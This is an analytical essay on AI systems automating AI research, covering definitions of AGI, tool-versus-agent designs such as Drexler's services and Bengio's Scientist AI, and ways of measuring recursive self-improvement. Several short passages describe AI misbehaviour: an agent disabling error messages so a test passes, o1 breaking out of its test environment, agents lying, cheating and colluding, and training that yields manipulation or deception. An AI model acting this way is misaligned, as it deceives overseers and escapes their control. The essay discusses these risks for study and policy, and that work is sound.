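A smooth increase can also have abrupt effects. Workers could build Turing's atomic pile a little at a time and still cross the size at which the reaction starts to grow. AI research may have a similar threshold, but there is no particular reason for it to be at human level. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating even though people always do some of the tasks, as long as the share they do shrinks fast enough and the AI systems become efficient enough.

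There may also be several thresholds. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, argues that "AGI" is no longer a useful term because AI is far better at some things than at others, so systems will meet different definitions at very different times. She suggests naming the specific milestone instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For example, a company could automate its research while still depending on people to run the power station.

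On this view, most of the five claims can be true before a system equals its makers. People have always been able to copy software and run it all night. The uses of AI became hard to list once chatbots were general-purpose. Toner dates this to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when it was below human level in most ways. AI systems already do part of the work on their successors, and checking that work gets harder as they do more of it.

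Only the claim about replacing people throughout a process requires an AI that nearly equals them, at least in AI research. Much of the gain in speed could come before that point. But as long as AI research needs people for some essential task, they can halt it by refusing to do that task, whereas once AI can do all of those tasks, they would have to shut the research down.

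## Is there one general ability to replicate?

It is hard to say when an AI has caught up with its makers, because its capability may not be a single quantity like weight. Treating capability as a single quantity is reasonable for people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists sum up this pattern in a single factor, *g*. AI systems need not follow it, and one can be excellent at calculus but unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

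### A score over every possible task

The most ambitious definition, which lies behind the scale that Genewein and colleagues use, leaves people out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

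- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.
- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of guessing coin tosses for money is one example.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
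- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58.

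Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is complicated enough to have a tiny weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it could learn a little in many environments. This ranking fits the ordinary view of Deep Blue as a narrow system. But AI research is also a complicated environment, so skill at it adds almost nothing to a system's score. Two systems could therefore have nearly the same score and differ enormously in how well they build AI.

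Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value but no finite calculation is sure to reach it. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is also impossible to compute. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a chatbot, not the finished chatbot.

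### Doing a task or learning it

A young child learns quickly but can do very little, so whether the child is as intelligent as an adult depends on what "intelligent" means. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) find that definitions of artificial general intelligence differ in the same way. Some require a system to be able to do the tasks already, while others require only that it be able to learn them. The definitions also differ over which tasks count.

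In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. AlphaGo Zero is less impressive by this standard because it needed millions of games to become so good at Go, while a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

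Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by what a system can do. Their *Levels of AGI* (2024) rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The performance levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A chess program can be Superhuman at its narrow task without being general. Genewein and colleagues take AGI to mean the Competent level, which they describe as the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

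*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, using a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
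| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a text, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
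| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These tests cover abilities that most educated adults have, and leave out physical skills and professional know-how. A system with 100 points might therefore be a poor AI researcher. A system that could not process sound would lose ten points, though it might do AI research well.

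### One system, several scores

GPT-5's total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so ten points for mathematics make up for zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general intelligence needs all of these abilities at once, and recalculates the total in several ways:

- The ordinary average is 58%, a point above the published total.
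- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 16%.
- The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily, is 0%.
- Fourati's own measure, which averages over the whole range from the harmonic mean to the ordinary one, is 24%.

A score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a very small positive number. The 16% depends on how small that number is. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, which is closer to the 24% than to the 58%. This is weak support for the 24%, because results on another test might have been closer to 58%.

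The right average depends on what the system is for. Suppose a research project has six phases that must all succeed, and an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of five phases and a 30% chance at the sixth. Its average is 87.5%, but if nobody helps and the failures are independent, it will complete only about 29% of its projects. The ordinary average is a fair guide for a laboratory that keeps people for the sixth phase, but a laboratory that wants to hand over the whole process should pay more attention to the lowest score.

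The definitions differ on GPT-5 in the same way. A system with no long-term memory would count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues if it performed at the median human level on *most* cognitive tasks, but it would never count for Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Are people general?

Most of these definitions use people as the example of a general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied that people are generally intelligent. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough possible sequences of moves.

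Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines (idealized computers) and could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

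LeCun answered in writing in February 2026, in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and Wyder. They argue that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they argue, because they can't see their own blind spots.

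The Turing machine argument is weak for another reason. A home computer from the 1980s is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. A machine that can run any program still has to find the right one. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better, because it concerns what people have actually done. Hunter-gatherers never needed to design neural networks, yet some of their descendants do. So the range of human abilities includes AI research, whether or not "general" is the right word for it.

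The two men disagreed less about the state of the technology. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

LeCun's position also allows for an AI as capable as its makers. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they cannot. AI research is a task people can do, so a laboratory that reached this goal would have a system that could outdo its own staff, even though LeCun would not call that system general.

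### What "no free lunch" proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, a set of results from the 1990s about the limits of learning. One of them, by David Wolpert, is easy to see in a small case:

1. A program has seen ten emails, each with the label "spam" or "not spam", and must label an eleventh.
2. Consider every possible rule for labelling emails that agrees with the first ten labels.
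3. Half of these rules mark the eleventh email as spam and half do not.
4. Whatever the program guesses, it is right under exactly half of the rules.

Every learning method, even the best spam filter, therefore averages 50% accuracy on unseen emails across all possible rules. A related theorem is that every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds.

Spam filters work in practice despite the theorem, because its average counts every rule equally and almost all of those rules are random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by considering how far a short program can compress the data. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Real data can usually be shortened by far more, so they contain patterns that a learner can find.

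Very different kinds of data also seem to share some of this structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on web pages as images, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned to make good predictions even though the tables had no spatial pattern for them to use. The history of the field also suggests this, since one type of network, the transformer, now does jobs that used to need separate designs for text and images.

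The theorems show that a learner has to make assumptions about the world, and that no learner can be best at everything if all conceivable problems count equally, but they don't rule out one system being good at all the things people care about. They are also a poor objection to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight. Under that weighting there is a best agent, AIXI, and the obstacle is that nobody can compute it.

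The weighting itself is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity but welcomes their effort to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments suggest that the data people collect tend to be simple, which gives some support for favouring simple environments, but not for halving the weight with each additional bit.

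Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system with limited resources that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. They allow an exception for a system that contains specialized parts and sends each task to the right one, as some large models already do. But to be as capable as its makers, a system has to match people, not beat every specialist, and people can do AI research even though they did not evolve to do it.

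### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute became less theoretical on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition, and reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that such announcements confuse the debate. Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, thought Astra fell short of the usual definitions.

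The best case for Astra is based on its ability to learn. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation defines AGI much as Chollet would, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

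Astra scored either 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on how much it could remember. It got the higher score in a setup that kept its private reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, it kept only the notes it chose to write. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' objection that the 99.9% relied on special software. But people remember their own reasoning too, so the higher score may be fairer for comparing Astra with a person, while the lower one may be fairer for comparing it with other models. The article also reports a complaint that the published score had risen from 98.6% in a draft. ARC Prize's results include both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different effort settings, so OpenAI could choose the higher figure without making it up.

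ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra's efficiency in actions also did not make it cheap to run. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition is much weaker. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. These are good scores for an AI, but a system that fails at more than half of a set of workflows has not been shown to outperform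 the people who do them. Astra scored 61 on an index of many benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as OpenAI's previous model, and did worse than that model at customer support and at reasoning over long documents.

Astra was far better than its predecessor at learning new games but level with it on a broad average. Some of the disagreement also comes from a changing standard for AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder. He thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

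### Which abilities the concern needs

This unevenness, or *jagged capability*, makes "as capable as its makers" a misleading phrase. A system that matched its makers on average might still be unable to do a phase of research that everything else depends on. But matching them at every task would require abilities irrelevant to research, such as keeping a musical beat. The concern applies to a system that is at least as good as its makers at every task essential to AI research. By the time its weakest essential skill reached their level, it would probably be far better than they are at most of the others.

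AI agents can also be good at some parts of research and bad at others. Research & Development World describes agents that had six days and budgets of $3,000 to do research projects. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject". An average across these skills would have made the agents look like decent researchers.

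The list of necessary skills is not fixed either. Each generation of AI systems brings faults and experiments that nobody has seen before, so a system that could do only today's research tasks would soon need people again. To keep working without them, a system has to be able to learn new tasks, which is the part of Chollet's definition that matters most here. This learning need not all happen inside the model. Astra's two scores suggest that better arrangements for memory can provide some of it, and a company can retrain a model when a new kind of task appears.

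The concern therefore does not depend on a single general ability, or on anyone agreeing what AGI means. Scientific American similarly argues that what matters is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. But whether the abilities have a common source could affect how soon such a system arrives. If they do, progress on one should bring progress on the rest, and the last gaps in AI research may close with little special effort. If they are separate, a laboratory may have to solve each one in turn, and one persistent weakness could delay the loop for years. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues do not fit either case neatly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities improved, some greatly, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not improve at all.

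## Could many limited tools do the same work?

A laboratory could divide the skills of AI research among separate programs, using one to write code, another to plan experiments and a third to monitor training runs, while its staff chose the goals and passed work from one program to the next. If such tools provided most of the benefits of a general agent, people could avoid the concern by not building the agent.

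Several researchers have proposed this, but they differ over which part of an agent to leave out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program plays well and prefers winning to losing, but it can only move pieces. They argue that people could lose control only of a system with all three parts, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Each part is a matter of degree, so it is hard to tell when a system lacks one.

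### Advice instead of action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became MIRI. He complained that it took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent, and compared two kinds of program:

- An *agent* works out which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then carries out that action.
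- A *tool* makes the same calculation, but then shows a person the best action, its likely effects and some alternatives.

Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it has no goal that depends on the driver obeying it. He wanted to remove the danger of a machine that deceives or overrides people to achieve its goal.

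He thought tools could improve AI too. A tool could run a fixed number of rounds of improvement, then stop and leave its makers with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why.

A driver can easily see that a route is wrong, but a plan with a thousand steps is much harder to check. Its summary might leave out a serious side effect even though nothing in the program aims to deceive. *Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. If somebody asks a tool for the cheapest realistic way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI do the work, because it is the most capable worker available. The person can refuse, but only by rejecting the tool's top-ranked plan.

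### A service for each task

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. Drexler thinks a service that translates documents, for example, could be superhuman and still safe. Together, the services would eventually cover nearly every task, including developing new services. Someone who needed a new ability would ask a development service to build a system for it, so no system would have to modify itself.

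Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes AI research as already moving this way. Researchers once had to derive the equations for adjusting a neural network by hand. Software then automated the job, which opened the field to many more people. Newer tools choose training settings, search the literature and write faster code for chips. Researchers use them to build better AI, including better tools. In Drexler's words, "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because coordinating the tools is one more task that a tool can do.

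The proposal avoids having a single system with lasting goals, which is meant to remove the danger of one opaque agent gaining power over people. It does not remove the danger that progress will be too fast to follow. Drexler considers automating research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

His answer on speed is that people can guide and monitor research without taking part in every step. He would let basic research run fast and take more care with systems that act in the world. This is persuasive for something like faster chip code, which a laboratory can test before using. It is less persuasive for a technique that makes models more capable in general, because nobody can list in advance what the resulting models could do.

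### Prediction without a goal

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goal. It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* then answers questions using all the theories. Suppose two theories are equally good, but an action has a 60% chance of causing harm under the first and no chance under the second. The inference machine would put the risk at 30%, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would report no risk.

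The system must also distinguish "somebody wrote this" from "this is true". A model trained to imitate text learns to write what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence to be explained by the writer's beliefs and motives as well as by the facts.

It could still help to plan research. Suppose a new training recipe has made a model better at mathematics, and the cause is equally likely to be new data or a longer run. A laboratory could test the new data in a short run. Say this has a 90% chance of success if the data were the cause, and 10% if they were not. The expected information from the test, in bits, is

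1 − H(0.9) = 0.53, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The 1 is the uncertainty about the result before the test, and H(0.9) is the uncertainty that would remain if the laboratory knew the cause. A test with chances of 60% and 40% would give only 0.03 bits. The system can therefore rank the tests without preferring any result, and people would carry out the tests.

The danger here is that training may accidentally give an AI a hidden goal. If training rewards answers that users like, it may favour answers that manipulate them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives flattery as a mild result and deception as a severe one. LawZero is the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded to build Scientist AI.

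Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. This version therefore forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of an answer. The predictor learns from a fixed set of statements. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would need coordinated errors across many answers, and nothing in the training favours such errors.

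The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. The step that turns ordinary text into properly labelled statements so far has a list of requirements but no finished method. According to the 2025 paper, the methods for generating theories have worked only on short theories in particular fields. Scientist AI is a serious design, but nobody yet knows whether it can match the models that companies sell.

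### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) takes "AGI" to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would forbid only systems with high levels of all three. He argues that such a system could replace people wholesale and escape their control. He calls systems that avoid the combination "Tool AI". Under his proposal, people could join these tools into larger systems as long as they kept oversight of the whole.

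He proposes that governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits.

Aguirre also wants to prevent mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies, both of which a perfectly obedient general agent could still cause. But his definition fits AI research badly, because a system good only at that might not count as general. The caps on computing power might restrain such a system, but the liability rule might not cover it.

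### One search, run two ways

A routine experiment illustrates the difference between tools and an agent. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the highest *learning rate* that works for a small model. The learning rate is a number that sets how much each training step changes the model. The staff have 1,000 rates to choose from. They know that the lowest works, and that if one rate fails, all higher ones fail too. Each test takes six hours and costs $100 in computing.

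If the laboratory uses separate services, a planning service suggests tests and a person approves them. A coding service writes the scripts, another service runs only what the person approved, and an analysis service reports the next morning. This allows one round of tests a day. If the laboratory instead gives one agent the goal, a budget and access to the computers, the agent starts each test as soon as the last one ends.

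| Arrangement | Tests | Time | Computing cost | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services, all tests at once | 999 | 1 day | $99,900 | 1 |
| Services, two batches | 62 | 2 days | $6,200 | 2 |
| Services, one test at a time | 10 | 10 days | $1,000 | 10 |
| One agent, one test at a time | 10 | 2.5 days | $1,000 | 1, at the start |

Ten tests are enough because each halves the remaining range, and ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. With two batches, the first 31 tests divide the range into 32 blocks, and another 31 locate the answer within one block. The costs exclude staff time and running the AI systems.

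In this case the services can finish sooner than the agent if the laboratory spends about six times as much on computing, which it could not do if each test cost a million dollars. But if each test also took ten days, a day's wait for approval would lengthen the search only from 100 days to 110. The agent's advantage is largest in work with hundreds of small decisions that depend on one another, such as finding a bug.

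The arrangements also differ in oversight. With the separate services, a person who sees each round may notice that the failures come from a faulty chip rather than the learning rate. The agent can both start runs and rewrite the test, which no single service can do. If the test counts a run as successful whenever no error message appears, the agent could pass it by turning off the messages, and the staff would have to discover this from its records. The services lose this advantage if the person approves each round without reading it.

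For this search, the laboratory could match a general agent's speed without using one. A person could approve the halving rule in advance and let a simple program follow it. That program would be a service in Drexler's sense. This works because somebody knew the whole procedure beforehand, but nobody knows the whole procedure beforehand for much of AI research.

### Why agents might win anyway

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both economically and at learning. One economic reason is that customers want results, so someone asking for directions would rather have a car that takes them there. Another is that keeping a person in the process costs more as the machines get faster, because the person becomes the slowest step.

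The person may also eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the people on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

The argument about learning is that a system that can act can choose what to learn from. In the search above, ten well-chosen tests replaced 999. Theorists have found the same pattern in some simple learning problems, where reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. A program with 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat could ask for more pictures of cats. It could also decide how long to work on each problem, or try different designs for itself.

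Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out safety. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computer, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. A system can make them without access to the outside world or a goal that outlasts its task. Scientist AI would get some of the same benefit by ranking experiments for people to run. The argument about learning therefore supports giving systems some choices, but not necessarily building general agents. The economic argument is harder to answer, because removing people saves time and money however the system learned. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

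### Can a set of services become an agent?

Even if every part of a system is a harmless tool, the whole may not be. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps without meaning to:

1. A program asks the AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. The program carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to the next question and asks again.

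The loop has a goal and a memory between questions, even though the AI has neither. The laboratory's services would form a similar loop if the laboratory only removed the person who approves each round. The planning service's suggestions would then go straight to the service that runs experiments, and the results would come straight back.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes the related point that anyone who can build a safe and capable AI, from tools or otherwise, can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. Drexler also says one risk of his plan is that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

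A network might also start to act like an agent without anyone wanting it to. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Those systems were already agents, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about networks of limited services.

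Drexler argues that broad capability does not require one unified goal-seeker. Each service can do its own task efficiently without the system as a whole pursuing a goal, much as a town's shops can supply almost everything people need without a common plan. He thinks collusion between systems is fragile and that people can disrupt it, for example by having the systems compete and check one another. He also says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

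The answer is right about what is possible, but a business is also made up of people with limited jobs, and it can pursue profit for decades because its managers direct them. The important question is whether some part of the system holds a lasting goal and steers the rest. In Drexler's plan people do the steering, so its safety depends on them staying in control. The services may also be less independent than they look, because companies now adapt one large model to many purposes. The planner, the coder and the checker could all be copies of the same model, with the same faults.

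### What companies are building

Leading developers now sell general agents and use them in their own research. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to customer demand. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its makers intend this. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

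This counts against Drexler's 2019 claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value", but it counts less against the rest of his account. Many of today's agents get a task, a budget and a deadline from a person, which makes them services by his definition. A system that set its own research questions would be much harder to call a service. According to Fortune, the AI researcher OpenAI plans for 2028 could set its own.

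Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Aguirre's caps would be one such measure, but they need governments to act together.

If companies build general agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI check each action an agent proposes and block any that look too dangerous. They write that this works only if Scientist AI is at least as capable as the agent it guards. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will spend part of the C$300 million on computing power. If Gwern is right that agents learn better, LawZero will have to keep up with them using a method that learns less well, and with far less money than the companies that build them.

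## How can AI systems improve AI systems?

The agents that companies use in their research can improve AI in several ways, some much quicker than others. A modern agent has two parts: a trained *model*, which is a network of billions of numbers (its weights), and a *harness*, the ordinary program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a record of its work. An AI system can improve another system, or itself, by changing either part. It can also change what the model depends on, such as its training data or the chips that run it.

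### From prompts to chips

All these changes go through the same cycle. A person or an AI system proposes a change, a test measures its effect, and a rule determines whether it is kept. Deeper changes usually take longer to test.

| Part | Proposal | Test | What stays if it works | Rough time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | The model writes a note or a new instruction | Another attempt at the task | The text | Minutes |
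| Harness | An agent edits the program's code | The new version tries a set of tasks | The new code | Hours |
| Training data | A model writes examples and a filter removes bad ones | A training run on the rest | The examples and the new weights | Hours to days |
| Training methods | An agent edits the training recipe | A training run with each recipe | The best recipe | Minutes for a tiny model, up to weeks for a large one |
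| Architecture | Mostly people, with help from agents | Training runs with the new design, first small and then large | The design | Days to months |
| Chips | Engineers or a search program change a circuit | Simulation, then manufacture | The chip | Years |

Reflexion (2023) improves a model at the shallowest level, by adding to its prompt without changing its weights. When the model fails a task, it writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the prompt for similar tasks. With these notes, a model solved 91% of a set of Python problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for the previous best result, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI. The gain disappears if somebody deletes the notes.

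STaR (2022) improves a model by updating its weights. The model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on that reasoning before producing the next batch. For problems the model cannot solve, STaR gives it the answer and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. People still choose the problems and supply the answers.

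*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes agents that develop training methods by writing several versions of a training run, comparing them, dropping the weak ones and merging the good ones. The agents also rewrite the tools that diagnose what went wrong. According to *AutoRL* (2026), a person still confirmed each launch and each promotion of a new version in the reported setup.

People do more of the work on architecture. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, rates how independently AI worked on eleven of the model's development tasks, on a scale of one to five. Running experiments and deploying the model got a four, meaning that AI worked alone towards goals that people had set. Designing the architecture and the learning algorithm got a two. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and a fixed test scores them, on hardware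 designs as well as algorithms. A simulation can quickly show whether a new circuit gives the right answers, so most of the wait for a new chip is for its manufacture.

A laboratory can also move a gain from one level to another, such as from the harness to the model. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first extends the harness so that the model can solve new problems. It then trains the model on records of its successes and removes the extension, which would otherwise make every later run more expensive.

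### Three things with one name

AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some use the term whenever AI contributes anything to a better model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. People use it for three different things:

- *Repeated optimisation*: a fixed procedure tries many changes and keeps those that raise a score. AlphaGo Zero's training is an example, because its learning procedure was the same on the last day as on the first.
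- *AI doing AI research*: an AI system does some of its makers' work, such as writing training code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that people have used each generation of models to help build the next for years.
- *Recursive improvement proper*: the improved system is measurably better than its predecessor at making the next improvement.

The first two can make AI much better without the third. An agent might cut the cost of training by 5% every month for a year without getting any better at finding such savings. For the same reason, scores on OpenAI's RSI Index (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) are easy to misread. The index measures how well a model does AI research, not how close it is to recursive improvement. Huxiu explains that it covers tasks such as repairing research systems and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5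 scored 41.7%.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recursive self-improvement requires a system to revise the mechanism by which it improves and then use the revised mechanism in later rounds. This definition excludes AlphaGo Zero, but a system could meet it while making its mechanism worse.

### The swap test

The *improver* is whatever proposes the changes, such as an agent or a set of instructions. An experiment that compares two versions of the improver can settle whether it has got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this experiment a *swap test* in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

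1. Take an earlier improver and a later one from the same process.
2. Give each of them an identical copy of one AI system to improve.
3. Give both the same budget.
4. Compare the two resulting systems on tasks that played no part in the process.
5. Repeat the comparison, because one pair of runs could differ by luck.

Recursive improvement has happened if a later improver achieves a larger average gain than an earlier one when each works on the same system.

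An ordinary run cannot show whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the system being improved changes along with the improver. Suppose system A can gain only 0.1 points whichever improver works on it, and system B can gain 0.8. If the earlier improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look eight times better even though the two were equally good. Similarly, a better improver may show smaller gains because its system has little left to fix.

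Many researchers run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. Comparing the runs shows whether letting the improver change helped overall. But the two runs soon work on different systems, so the comparison does not show that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start.

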